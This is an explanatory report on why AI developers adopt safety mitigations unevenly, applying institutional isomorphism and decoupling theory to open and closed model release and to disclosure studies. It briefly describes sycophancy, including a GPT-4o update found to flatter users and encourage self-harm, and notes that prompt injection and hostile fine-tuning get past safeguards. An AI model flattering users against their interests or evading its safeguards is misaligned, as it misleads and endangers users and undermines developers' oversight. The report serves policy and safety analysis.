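# Why safety mitigations spread unevenly among AI developers

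## Three failures, their remedies and two ways to release a model

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, fail in ways their developers know about. A mitigation is anything a developer does to make such a failure rarer or less harmful, such as cleaning the training data, filtering the model's answers or banning an abusive customer. Some developers adopt a new mitigation within months, while others adopt it late, or announce it and change little. These differences arise partly from how companies come to resemble one another and partly from the technology. This report covers the technology first because it determines which mitigations a developer can use at all.

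Much of the work on mitigations has addressed three failures. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. For example, a lawyer asks for precedents, and the model invents a case with a plausible name, court and date. Misuse is the use of a model to cause harm, as when a criminal has it write code to break into a company's network. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users even when doing so is untruthful or against their interests, as when it calls a hopeless business plan inspired.

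A user who misuses a model usually harms someone else, whereas the other two failures usually harm the user, who often doesn't notice. This difference affects which remedies can work.

### From training data to service

Developers first train a model on text containing trillions of tokens, which are words or word fragments. This training sets the model's weights, which *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) defines as the numerical parameters that determine how the model behaves.

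The earliest mitigations apply to the training data. Developers commonly block websites full of adult or toxic material, and some also filter out text on dangerous subjects so that the model never learns them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model gains most of its core knowledge in this phase, and that knowledge is hard to remove later. Filters aimed at whole scientific fields, such as the biology relevant to weapons, have greatly reduced models' knowledge of the subject. One such filter needed less than 1% of the computing power of the training run that followed, but it also removed many harmless documents. Filtering has done much less against simpler tendencies, such as toxicity, and one version of it proved ineffective on gpt-oss, a family of models from OpenAI. It probably does little against sycophancy,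 which is also a tendency, though that is an inference from experiments on other things. Filtering out hacking knowledge is awkward for a different reason, because the knowledge used to find a hole in a program is also used to close it.

The next stage is fine-tuning, further training on a smaller body of material that shapes how the model answers. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's outputs and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they rate highly. Developers use fine-tuning against all three failures, training models to give truthful answers, decline tasks beyond their abilities and refuse harmful requests. However, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) point out in *International AI Safety Report* that human ratings can be inconsistent, incomplete or systematically wrong. A rater who enjoys agreement will reward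 it, so fine-tuning can produce sycophancy as well as reduce it.

To counter misuse, developers add adversarial training, in which they write attacks meant to draw out harmful behaviour and train the model to refuse them. The gains have been modest. In developers' reported figures for major models released between April 2024 and July 2025, the success rate of prompt injection, meaning inputs built to get around safeguards, fell slightly over time, but an attacker with ten tries still got through about half the time.

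Finally, the developer builds a service around the model. It can filter what users type and what the model answers, and the filter may be a separate model, called a guard model. It can verify its customers' identities, watch accounts for signs of abuse and close them. It can attach a search engine so that the model can look up facts. It can also replace the model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT, and outside evaluation found the new version excessively sycophantic and inclined to encourage self-harm. OpenAI then went back to the previous version, as Casper and colleagues recount.

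Because each of these measures can fail, developers combine them, which Bengio and colleagues call defence-in-depth. They tend to add more safeguards as models become more capable. During 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each added tighter security, controls on use and real-time monitoring because their own tests could not rule out that new models would help someone make a biological weapon. A year later, OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, and it required stronger safeguards for the release.

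These mitigations are either weight-level or service-level, and the difference matters a good deal for how they spread. Data filtering and fine-tuning are weight-level mitigations. They change the model's weights, so anyone who copies the weights also gets the mitigation, though they can remove it with further training. Filters, account checks and rollbacks are service-level mitigations. They run around the model on the developer's servers, so they aren't copied with the weights.

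The remedies for the three failures depend to different degrees on the two levels. Closing accounts is a sensible response to criminal use, but it doesn't help when a model invents court cases, because the user has done nothing wrong. Most of what developers do about sycophancy has to happen in training. Losing the service level should therefore do the most harm to efforts against misuse, although it also removes the ability to withdraw a bad version, which helps with all three failures.

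### Closed and open release

A closed developer offers a model only through its own service and keeps the weights private. An open-weights developer publishes the weights, so others can download the model, run it on their own machines and change it without asking. Several companies do both, with different models.

An open-weights release provides less than an open-source one. Anyone may inspect, reuse and rebuild all of an open-source program. Özcan and colleagues observe that many "open" AI releases leave out the training data or the full code needed to reproduce the model from scratch. People still use the term "open source" loosely. For example, Hugging Face's *Welcome GPT OSS, the new open-source model family from OpenAI!* (2025) applies it to models whose training data OpenAI did not release.

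A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to withdraw the model. OpenAI could roll back its GPT-4o update for every user at once, but it can't do that with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. OpenAI can publish a better version, but the old copies will still work.

In late 2026, the leading closed developers are American. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, puts OpenAI and Anthropic in the first tier and Google and xAI in the second. All four keep the weights of their strongest models private. The best-known open-weights developers are Chinese: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI with its Kimi models, Zhipu AI with GLM, and Alibaba with Qwen. Europe has Mistral, in Paris. Reflection, an American newcomer, announced its first open model in October 2026.

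OpenAI and Google each release both open and closed models, and in each case the open model is the weaker one. OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025 but keeps Astra closed. Google DeepMind's product page for its open family, *Gemma*, describes "lightweight" models built from the same technology as its closed Gemini models. Gemma has still been widely downloaded, with *Inside the Gemmaverse* (Farabet and Lacombe, 2026) reporting a billion downloads.

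Alibaba both sells access to its models and publishes weights, but it is less clear whether it permanently withholds the weights of any current Qwen model. It began selling access to Qwen3.8-Max, the largest model in its series, on 3 August 2026, and 祝 (2026), in *阿里正式发布Qwen3.8 其中最大尺寸模型Qwen3.8-Max预计下周开源*, reported that the weights were expected to follow a week later. Nordqvist (2026), in *Alibaba updates Qwen3.8 Max as Chinese AI rivals target workplace tools*, counts the company among those that compete with low prices and downloadable models.

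Meta, for years the leading American advocate of open weights, now releases both open and closed models. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) introduced the company's strongest model on 12 October 2026. The model is available through Meta's programming interface and its coding product, and Kitson (2026) reported in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Meta wants to keep it proprietary. Three days after launching Wonder, Meta released the weights of a weaker model, which it announced in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).

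The open release shows what a developer can do when it knows its model will run without service-level safeguards. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training to make it harder to misuse "as a standalone model without system guardrails", according to the model card, the document that describes a model's abilities, tests and limits. Meta still advises anyone who deploys the model to add guardrails. Lambert thinks the model is probably a retrained version of the earlier Muse Spark 1.2. If so, the additional training lowered its score on a common index of model ability by only about one point. The licence also includes an acceptable use policy and requires a separate agreement for companies with revenue above $20 million a month. Lambert expects many users to ignore the licence.

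Mistral releases the weights of its flagship model. It offered Mistral Large 4 as a preview on its own service from 6 October 2026 and promised the weights by the end of the month. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that they were released on the 29th. The model was therefore closed for about three weeks.

If closed and open developers differ in how much they do about a failure, the difference can't simply be put down to openness, because the two groups differ in too many other ways. The closed leaders are all American, while the open field is mostly Chinese. By Lambert's count, without Muse Spark Open and Reflection's model, more than twenty Chinese open models would be better than the best Western one. Comparing closed with open developers therefore largely means comparing the United States with China, where laws and customers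 are different. Budgets also matter, since safety staff and testing cost the same whether or not a developer releases the weights, and a startup has less to spend than Google.

Size complicates the comparison further, because open models can be small or very large. Google's are small, while Xinhua's *Alibaba unveils latest AI model with enhanced coding, reasoning capabilities* (2026) lists 2.8 trillion parameters for Moonshot's Kimi K3, which Moonshot says is the largest open model in the world. Capability may matter more than size. If developers build their heaviest safeguards when a model crosses a danger threshold, a developer whose models trail the leaders will have fewer of those safeguards for that reason alone. In late 2025, Bengio and colleagues estimated that open models were somewhat less than a year behind the leading models.

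Mistral measured how often open models refuse malicious requests about cyberattacks and averaged the results over three public collections of test prompts.

| Open-weights model | Developer | Malicious cyber requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | 97% |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 94% |
| GLM-5.3 | Zhipu AI | 87% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Google | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 51% |

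Mistral ran the tests and ranked first in them, so the results call for some caution. The figures also describe the models as their developers shipped them, before anyone had tampered with the weights. Even so, openness cannot explain a 46-point gap between models that are all open. The developer's country does not explain it either, since two Chinese models scored 94% and 51%. The preview of Mistral Large 4, from the weeks when only Mistral could run it, refused 95%. Releasing the weights evidently did not require weaker refusals, though Mistral had trained the model further between the preview and the release.

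### Documents, practices and behaviour

When people say a mitigation is "spreading", they may mean a document, a practice or a model behaviour. The document might be a model card or a frontier safety framework, in which a developer sets out which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it does when a model has them. The practice is what staff actually do, such as filtering data, running tests and monitoring user accounts. The behaviour is what the model does, such as how often it refuses, makes things up or flatters users.

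A safety document, the practice it describes and the behaviour that practice is meant to produce can each spread without the others. Meta had published a safety framework before it released its most advanced open models in 2025, yet Özcan and colleagues found no public assessment of those models against it. Outsiders could not tell whether Meta had done the assessments privately. For Muse Spark Open, Meta reported that it had evaluated the model under its current framework and put detailed results in the model card, so its practice now matches its document more closely. On gpt-oss, filtering was applied but failed to produce the intended behaviour. A developer can also reproduce some of a rival model's behaviour by training on its outputs, without having done any of the rival's safety work.

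The three also differ in how easy they are to observe. Anyone can count documents. At least twelve companies had frontier safety frameworks by November 2025, more than twice as many as a year before, according to Bengio and colleagues. Anyone with access to a model can test its behaviour. Practices are the hardest to observe because outsiders mostly learn of them through the documents, and Casper and colleagues complain that model cards often omit even how much data the developer filtered out. Evidence that developers are becoming more alike will therefore tend to come from their documents, which are the easiest of the three to make alike.

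Bengio and colleagues describe open and closed developers who regularly borrow each other's techniques, while Özcan and colleagues found large disparities in safety practice and no common standard for deciding which models are safe to publish. Both can be true, since companies can share a method and still differ in how much they spend on it or when they think it necessary. Are developers becoming more alike in what they publish, what their staff do, and how their models behave?

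## How institutional theory explains why organisations grow alike

Sociologists have asked much the same question about schools, hospitals, banks and railways. Their best-known answer is institutional isomorphism, the process by which organisations in the same field come to resemble each other for reasons other than efficiency. The idea comes from *The Iron Cage Revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 1983, reprinted 2000), which had more than 68,000 citations on Google Scholar by October 2023.

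Stanford GSB's *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity* traces Powell's interest in conformity partly to seeing brightly dressed students rush into the bathrooms before job interviews and come out in sober business wear. The students believed employers would not take them seriously otherwise.

The older explanation was that competition makes organisations alike, because badly organised firms fail and the survivors have all arrived at the same efficient form. DiMaggio and Powell argued that the state and the professions had since replaced the market as the main force. They also described a paradox, that managers acting rationally to change their own organisations make them more alike. If five AI developers each set out to improve their safety work and begin by looking at what the other four do, all five will change, and they will probably end up more alike.

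Competition still matters. Powell (2023) begins a 75-word slide summary of the article with the case where competition is fierce and selection by performance is intense. AI developers compete hard on what their models can do, which customers can compare. But customers can't easily tell which developer guards better against biological weapons, so pressures other than the market have more scope to shape those safeguards.

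### Fields and pressures

An organisational field consists of the suppliers, customers, regulators and rival producers that together make up a recognised area of activity. In AI, these are the developers, chip makers, cloud companies, business customers and government agencies. A field takes shape as its members interact more, sort themselves into leaders and followers, have more information to handle, and come to see themselves as part of the same enterprise.

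American and Chinese developers may not form one field. Although they borrow each other's techniques, they answer to different governments. That could limit how widely practices spread. *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* (Boxenbaum and Jonsson, 2017) reviews a study by Greve in which radio stations copied new competitive strategies through networks that stopped at the edge of their local markets. The copying produced clusters of similar stations instead of one uniform industry.

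DiMaggio and Powell named three pressures that make organisations in a field alike. Coercive pressure comes from law, government, courts or anyone else an organisation depends on. It can work without a direct order, as when a small manufacturer needs a quality certificate before a larger firm will buy from it. Mimetic pressure leads organisations that are uncertain about the right course to copy others that seem successful. Normative pressure comes from the shared training, standards and associations of a profession, whose members bring the same idea of proper work to every organisation that hires them.

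All three can operate without any evidence that the practice works. An organisation may still gain from conforming, because others reward it for being similar. A developer whose safety report looks like everyone else's may find it easier to sell to a bank, regardless of the report's quality.

### When similarity should grow

DiMaggio and Powell offered twelve hypotheses about when organisations become more alike, six about single organisations and six about whole fields. They did not have AI in mind, but most of their hypotheses yield fairly definite predictions about AI developers.

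Institutional theorists have proposed that the more one organisation depends on another, the more it will come to resemble it, especially if it has few other sources for what it needs. The stronger party can insist on its own ways of working. A developer that rents nearly all its computing power from one cloud company should therefore drift towards that company's rules on security and abuse. If most developers depend on the same few suppliers, the whole field should become more uniform.

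Customers have leverage too, but they have more over some developers than others. A closed developer needs its business customers to renew their contracts, so those customers can demand audits and certificates. Someone who downloads free weights has little to threaten the developer with. On this hypothesis, closed developers should converge faster than open-weights developers.

Frequent dealings with state agencies should also make organisations in a field more alike. Because AI laws differ between countries, we should expect American developers to grow more like each other, and Chinese developers to do the same, while the two groups remain different from one another.

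Uncertain technology should encourage imitation, because managers who can't tell which methods will produce the result they want copy organisations they consider successful. Of the three failures, sycophancy seems to fit this best, since the usual training method can both cause and reduce it. Hallucination is easier to deal with in one respect, because anyone can check whether a cited court case exists. The theory therefore predicts more copying of remedies for sycophancy than for hallucination. It also predicts that developers will copy whoever has the strongest models, even if the reasons for that strength are unrelated to safety.

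Vague goals should have a similar effect. "Release models responsibly" gives staff less guidance than "halve the number of invented citations". Documents that make broad commitments, such as frontier safety frameworks, should therefore grow alike sooner than engineering work on a measurable fault. Similarity should come fastest where there are few examples to copy. If only two developers have published a certain kind of document, a latecomer has few templates to choose from.

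Institutional theory also predicts that organisations will come to resemble others in their field if they hire by academic credentials or if their managers are active in trade and professional associations, and that more professionalised fields will become more uniform overall. If so, AI developers that recruit from the same doctoral programmes should favour the same mitigations, and a developer should become more like its rivals after joining an industry body.

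Hiring from rivals should also make developers more alike. Still and Strang found that an elite financial firm trying to learn from others copied highly prestigious firms and those from which it had recruited executives. A safety researcher who moves from a closed developer to an open-weights one can bring fine-tuning methods, but experience of monitoring accounts is less useful there. Professional networks should therefore spread weight-level mitigations between closed and open developers more readily than service-level ones.

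### Adoption on paper

Organisations with similar documents may work differently. Meyer and Rowan explained why in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), six years before DiMaggio and Powell's article. They distinguished an organisation's formal structure (its departments, stated goals and written policies) from its staff's daily work. Organisations adopt much of their formal structure because society believes it is rational to have. Meyer and Rowan called these beliefs myths. Such myths may be true, but people take them for granted without checking their effect on results.

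Organisations that conform to these myths gain legitimacy, the general acceptance that helps them obtain resources and survive. Conforming also offers some protection against blame, because a company that uses the accepted techniques looks responsible and can more easily defend itself against a charge of negligence, whether or not the techniques work.

However, the accepted structure may interfere with an organisation's work. The organisation can then keep the structure for show and carry on as before, which is called decoupling. Decoupling depends on outsiders trusting the organisation, because an inspection would reveal it. Boxenbaum and Jonsson infer that organisations that decouple will try to avoid or at least control scrutiny. A developer whose safety framework exists only on paper would therefore probably be reluctant to admit outside testers. Reluctance alone would be weak evidence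 of decoupling, since a developer with an excellent framework may also want to protect trade secrets.

Researchers have found decoupling in ordinary organisations. Managers at Swedish Rail expected a radical reform to cause near chaos, but the trains and their supervisors carried on almost undisturbed. Westphal and Zajac studied long-term pay plans for American chief executives and found that companies that adopted the plans late, under outside pressure, were less likely than early adopters to implement them. They also found that a company's market value rose when it adopted an approved practice, whether or not it implemented the practice. If AI investors react the same way, a developer that adopts a safety framework late has a reason to publish it but less reason to spend money implementing it.

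Decoupling doesn't always last. Edelman studied American employers that responded to equal-employment law by creating offices largely for show. The people hired to staff them tried to do the job, and the offices eventually changed what the organisations did. A nominal AI safety team might have the same effect if its members try to do the job.

A policy can also fail after staff have carried it out in full. *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) distinguishes two kinds of gap. In a policy–practice gap, the organisation does not do what its policy requires. In a means–ends gap, it does, but the activity does little to achieve the policy's purpose. For example, a university may faithfully run a system for monitoring teaching quality while knowing that the system measures quality badly. Bromley and Powell consider the means–ends gap the more common and consequential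 form today, because growing demands for accountability push organisations to carry out their policies. They expect this gap to make organisations more complicated, keep them in perpetual reform, and divert resources from their main goals.

Both gaps are possible in AI. A developer that promises to test every major model for dangerous abilities but skips the test has a gap between policy and practice. The data filter that proved ineffective on gpt-oss looks more like a gap between means and ends, since OpenAI did apply it. Outsiders can easily confuse the two, because the model misbehaves either way. Stricter inspection can catch a skipped test, but it can't make an ineffective filter work. It could even do harm. Wijen argues that where causes and effects are hard to see, rigid rules can remove the flexibility an organisation needs to achieve what the rules are for.

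A gap between policy and practice also does not prove bad faith. *Faking It or Muddling Through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) draws on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational corporations. It found that firms under identical pressures decoupled policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. When parts of a firm responded locally, without coordinating with each other, the decoupling could be deliberate or unplanned. The unplanned kind could occur at an AI company if the policy staff wrote a framework in good faith and the engineers never read it.

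### Ethics staff inside AI companies

Researchers have already applied this theory to the people technology companies hire to make AI more responsible. For *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 professionals in the United States, including engineers, product managers and researchers, who were working on AI ethics in industry or had done so within the previous three years. The study distinguishes whether these staff could establish regular practices from whether the practices changed any products.

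Ethics staff often managed to introduce standard release procedures, documentation and reusable technical tools, but Ahlawat and colleagues found significant decoupling between these practices and the direction of the products. Ethics staff had no authority over products and depended on the support of senior leaders. They struggled to convey harms that hadn't happened yet, and their aims conflicted with the features and launch dates that product teams cared about.

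It did help them to argue that regulators would require a change or that the change would improve product quality. The result was the "minimum viable ethics" of the title, which covers compliance and quality but is hard to extend beyond them. Normative pressure was more effective when backed by coercive pressure, including pressure from rules that did not yet exist.

Earlier studies, summarised by Ahlawat and colleagues, had similar findings. Ali and colleagues described ethics staff as entrepreneurs trying to change their companies from within, and also found that principles and practices were decoupled from products. Rakova and colleagues found that priorities were haphazard and nobody was accountable for decisions. Deng and colleagues observed staff "piggybacking", for instance by adding ethics questions to a privacy review that product teams already had to complete. Privacy is a discouraging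 precedent. Waldman argues that companies constrain their privacy professionals so heavily that their work ends up serving data collection.

If the same holds for the three failures, safety staff should find it easiest to get product teams to work on hallucination, because an invented fact is plainly a defect. Sycophancy should be harder, since users may enjoy it and a product team may count their enjoyment as success. This is an extrapolation, because the interviews were about AI ethics in general. They also reflect the ethics staff's view, and a product manager might have described events differently.

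### Objections to the theory

Mizruchi and Fein (1999) examined how researchers had used DiMaggio and Powell's article and found that they concentrated on imitation and neglected the other two pressures. Boxenbaum and Jonsson mention several possible reasons, including that theories about power were out of fashion among North American social scientists and that imitation is easier to study with the statistical methods they liked. A researcher who expects imitation could wrongly conclude that two AI developers with nearly identical policies copied each other, when a large customer had demanded the same text from both.

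This criticism applies more to the article's readers than to the article itself. Heugens and Lander later pooled earlier studies and found that all three pressures contribute to similarity among organisations. Powell wrote in his slides that "no one would have read" the article if it had dealt with all the complexities.

*Institutional Isomorphism Revisited* (Beckert, 2010) raises a deeper objection, arguing that each of the pressures can also make organisations less alike. Powerful actors don't always want others to resemble them. Colonial governments, for example, built institutions abroad that differed sharply from those at home. Professionals trained in different traditions may prefer different solutions. France, Britain and the United States faced similar conditions when they began building railways, yet each followed its own style of policy. Imitation also stops where people see the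 model as alien, as German lawmakers did when they rejected a British-style estate tax in the early twentieth century.

Beckert adds competition, which can push firms to copy the cheapest method or to look for a niche that no rival occupies. American colleges looked for niches, and Kraatz and Zajac found that the colleges' programmes became less alike as the field matured, contrary to what the theory predicts. An AI developer could likewise attract customers by refusing fewer requests than its rivals, and competition would then widen the differences between developers' safeguards against misuse.

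If the same pressure can produce either convergence or divergence, it explains the outcome only if one can say in advance which to expect. According to Beckert, a strong outside power, shared ways of thinking across borders and direct competition between similar products favour convergence. Divergence is more likely where existing practices have powerful defenders or where products differ. Beckert concedes that these conditions are still rather vague, and AI developers meet some of both kinds. Their chatbots are close substitutes, but a subscription to a closed service and a set of downloadable weights are different products, and the American and Chinese governments want different things.

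Oliver (1991) objected that organisations have more choice than institutional theory allows. They can conform to a demand, compromise, avoid it, defy it or try to manipulate its source. Suppose a government asks AI developers to let outsiders test each model before release. One developer agrees, another submits only its flagship model, a third launches in other countries, a fourth refuses, and a fifth lobbies to have the tests redefined. The same pressure has made the five developers less alike. Oliver recognised limits to this choice, and later evidence suggests that monitoring narrows it. Marquis and Qian found that companies were reluctant to decouple, or adopt a policy without following it in practice, when close ties to government made checks likely.

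The simplest rival explanation is that organisations facing the same problem find the same answer independently. Two developers whose models both help criminals may each build a filter without being influenced by the other. Technical limits can also make developers alike. No open-weights developer can close the account of someone who runs a downloaded copy, and social pressure did not cause that similarity. Boxenbaum and Jonsson also give the example of a state subsidy. Many organisations may adopt a structure because the subsidy makes it cheap, and so become similar without seeking anyone's approval.

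This objection is strong because most of the research cannot answer it. Many studies show that a practice spread and assume that the organisations became more alike as a result. Those that do measure similarity measure it in different ways. Ashworth, Boyne and Delbridge found a high degree of similarity among British public bodies when they measured compliance with what the bodies were under pressure to do, but much less when they measured whether the bodies were converging on a common practice. The same could easily be true of AI developers, who could all move in the direction regulators want without becoming more alike.

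### Telling the explanations apart

Schneiberg and Clemens survey research designs that can separate one mechanism of institutional influence from another, and urge researchers to do more than track adoption. To distinguish the mechanisms, it helps to know when and in what order organisations adopted a practice, how closely they copied it and how long they kept it. The predictions below extend DiMaggio and Powell's hypotheses to these features and add independent discovery for comparison.

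| Explanation | Who adopts first | When | How closely wording or method matches | When the pressure ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coercive pressure | Developers within reach of the law, or most dependent on the customer making the demand | Close to a legal deadline or the signing of a contract | Wording follows the demand; methods vary where it leaves them open | Developers cut back, unless staff have come to believe in the practice |
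| Mimetic pressure | A prominent developer, then others that are unsure what works | Soon after the leader's move becomes public, even without new evidence | Very closely, including arbitrary details and mistakes | Developers drop the practice when the leader does, or when they learn what works |
| Normative pressure | Developers with the most staff from the profession and the closest ties to its associations | Gradually, after hiring, training or a new professional standard | Shared methods and vocabulary, with wording that varies | The practice outlasts any one leader or law and fades as staff or professional opinion changes |
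| Independent discovery | Developers that meet the failure first or suffer most from it | After their own incidents or test results, whatever rivals are doing | Same function, with unrelated wording and details | The practice lasts as long as the failure does, since it never relied on outside pressure |

Timing is the least reliable of these signs. In an influential early study, Tolbert and Zucker argued that early adopters want a practice for its benefits and late adopters want it mainly for legitimacy. Kennedy and Fiss later found that early and late adopters alike expected both benefits and legitimacy. A developer that adopts a guard model two years after its rivals may be copying them, or it may only now have enough users to attract criminals.

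Similar filters are weak evidence that one developer copied another, because there are only so many ways to filter a chatbot's answers. Shared arbitrary details, such as the same odd threshold or the same error in both developers' documents, are stronger evidence because they are unlikely to be a coincidence. They could still come from a common source, such as a regulator's template or a consultant who worked for both.

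Controversial mitigations may spread in a different order. Briscoe and Safford found that a contested practice spread more when a former opponent adopted it than when a leader did, because the opponent's adoption signalled that the argument was largely over. Professionals can also slow a practice that offends their norms. Jonsson found that mutual fund firms with strong groups of financial analysts were slower to offer index funds. Researchers who prize openness might resist removing whole areas of science from the training data. In that case, the developers with the most professional staff would adopt the mitigation last, the reverse of what the table predicts for an accepted practice.

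Seeing what happens when pressure ends may be the most revealing test, but it requires a law to lapse or a leader to abandon its own practice. Even then the result may mislead, as it could have with Edelman's employers. If an AI law lapsed and the safety teams it had created carried on, their persistence would look like professional conviction to a later observer, who would not guess that the teams began under coercion.

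## What model cards and safety reports disclose

Almost every popular open model now comes with a model card, a format that Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019 while at Google. After they moved to Hugging Face, a large site for sharing open models, the site made the card a standard text file that accompanies a model. The site's template includes a section on bias, risks and limitations, but developers can leave it out.

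*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the model cards of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026.

| What Chae and colleagues looked for | Models out of 500 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A model card of any kind | 498 | 99.6% |
| An explicit licence | 425 | 85.0% |
| Safety-specific fields | 376 | 75.2% |
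| An acceptable use policy | 106 | 21.2% |

The format's inventors took it with them from one employer to another, which is how normative pressure is expected to work. The template probably did more to spread the format, because every developer that uploads a model to the site sees the template, including those with little interest in documentation.

The researchers searched the cards for safety terms based on a list of risks from NIST, the American standards agency. Terms about information security appeared for 288 models, terms about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons for 256, and terms about harmful bias for 183. A keyword search doesn't distinguish test results from disclaimers, and Chae and colleagues found that many safety sections contained a warning that a model "may generate harmful content" but didn't describe any test, any failure the developer had observed,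 or the kinds of attack that weaken the safeguards. The 75.2% is therefore closer to the share of cards that mention safety than to the share that report anything useful about it.

The share of models with a use policy, which sets out what people may not do with a model, depends heavily on whether Qwen's policy is counted. Alibaba has published one, but Chae and colleagues left it out because neither the model cards nor the licences refer to it. Qwen models made up 19.2% of the sample, so counting the policy would have raised the share from 21% to about 40%. Leaving it out was reasonable, because someone who downloads Qwen may never see the policy, and the licence for most Qwen models grants broad rights to use them for any purpose. Publishing a policy that the product's licence contradicts looks like decoupling, whether deliberate or not.

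Chae and colleagues also compared the wording of the cards by converting each text into numbers, with similar texts getting similar numbers. The cards clustered by developer, and Meta's and Google's contained more safety terms than Qwen's. Some clustering is expected because developers reuse text for different sizes of the same model. Still, the wording should have been more alike across developers if they had copied each other's cards or filled in a regulator's form.

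The number of downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many governance terms a model's documents contained (R² below 0.01). Evidently, users didn't favor models with fuller documentation, and developers didn't write more for models with more users. All 500 models were popular, however, so obscure models may still have worse cards. The developer's identity doesn't explain all of the variation either, since DeepSeek, Mistral and gpt-oss models appeared among both the thinly and the fully documented.

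### Safeguards and test results

A card can discuss safety at length without describing a single safeguard. Casper and colleagues therefore checked the documents of ten leading open language models for five particular kinds:

- selecting training data for safety
- training the model to resist tampering, such as fine-tuning that removes its safeguards
- testing what the model can do after someone has tampered with it
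- releasing the model in stages
- making copies of the model traceable

The sample covers the ten organisations with the most downloads on Hugging Face among those that had released a general-purpose model in 2025. It includes each organisation's most-downloaded model as of 15 October.

Six of the ten described some selection of training data. The documents for Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 covered it in one to three sentences. Those for OpenAI's gpt-oss, Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano and Microsoft's Phi-4 included a paragraph on it, and those for IBM's Granite 3.3 included a section. Only OpenAI reported testing its model after tampering. No developer mentioned any of the other three safeguards, and the documents for DeepSeek-R1 and Zhipu AI's GLM-4.5 mentioned none of the five.

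These results look worse than they are. Casper and colleagues counted only safeguards with a distinct use in open models. They left out ordinary refusal training, which closed developers also use, and filters, which users of an open model can switch off. Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia therefore get no credit for the guard models they have published. Developers may also have had little to report for some of the five safeguards. The best methods for resisting tampering fail after several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning, and the technical options for staged release, such as keeping part of the model on the developer's server, are immature.

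OpenAI had shown with gpt-oss that a developer could test how a model behaves after tampering before releasing it. None of the other nine developers in the sample reported such a test, though some may have run one. The sample closed about two months after OpenAI published gpt-oss, which was too soon to show whether rivals would copy the test.

Published results are rarer still among Chinese developers. SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found published model-specific safety results for 31 of them, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which summarises a Reuters story. Only nine models, or 1.1% of all releases, had results available by launch. For 813 releases, SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure at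 all.

The way releases were counted lowers the percentage. The count starts before ChatGPT existed and covers an average of 95 releases per company, so minor variants probably outnumber flagship models. But old releases and minor variants can't fully explain why the companies published so few results in nearly six years. SemiAnalysis looked only at Chinese companies, so we can't tell from its figures whether American ones do better.

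The companies may have tested far more models than they reported on. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes safety tests by CAICT, a Chinese government research institute. In July 2025 CAICT released evaluations of 15 models from three companies, including two models from DeepSeek. Its tests have found high risks in Chinese models, but it has published most results anonymously. A result that nobody can match to a model can't count towards SemiAnalysis's 31, even though the test took place.

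Developers that do publish results often leave out the details outsiders need to check them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their flagship models. The companies tended to report evaluations of their models' abilities and risks, but often gave too little detail for others to repeat them. None adequately disclosed how much the training data overlapped with the tests, which matters because a model that has already seen the test questions can score well without being more capable.

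Four of the indicators on mitigations in the model itself form a useful scale. The first requires a developer to list its mitigations, which it can do in a paragraph. The second requires it to connect each mitigation to a risk, and the third to measure each mitigation's effect. The fourth requires it to release the code and prompts that others need to repeat the measurement and check its claims.

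### Grades for whole companies

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine developers on 37 indicators in six areas. It is published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute collected evidence up to 3 June, and seven outside experts gave letter grades in the areas they knew. The overall score is the average across the six areas, four of which appear here.

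| Developer | Main form of release | Overall grade | Score | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Current harms | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Closed | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | Closed | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | Closed | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | B- |
| Meta | Both | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | C- | D- | D+ |
| Zhipu AI | Open | D- | 0.88 | F | D- | C- | D |
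| Alibaba | Both | D- | 0.87 | F | D- | C- | D |
| xAI | Closed | F | 0.65 | D- | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | Open | F | 0.47 | F | F | D- | D- |
| Mistral | Open | F | 0.33 | F | F | F | D- |

(The institute's text gives OpenAI a C+, but 2.28 falls just short of the usual 2.3.)

Closed developers score higher on average, with a mean of 1.90 against 0.56 for the three that mainly publish weights. But the groups overlap: xAI, a closed developer, fails and scores below Zhipu AI and Alibaba, which are both open. Mistral, also open, comes last. The three failing companies are from the United States, China and France, so nationality doesn't fully explain the results either.

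The five companies with a published safety framework are all American, and the four without one are Chinese or French. Having a framework did not guarantee a good grade. Reviewers found that xAI's framework had no procedure connecting its danger thresholds to release decisions, so the company could follow it fully and still release a model that had crossed a threshold.

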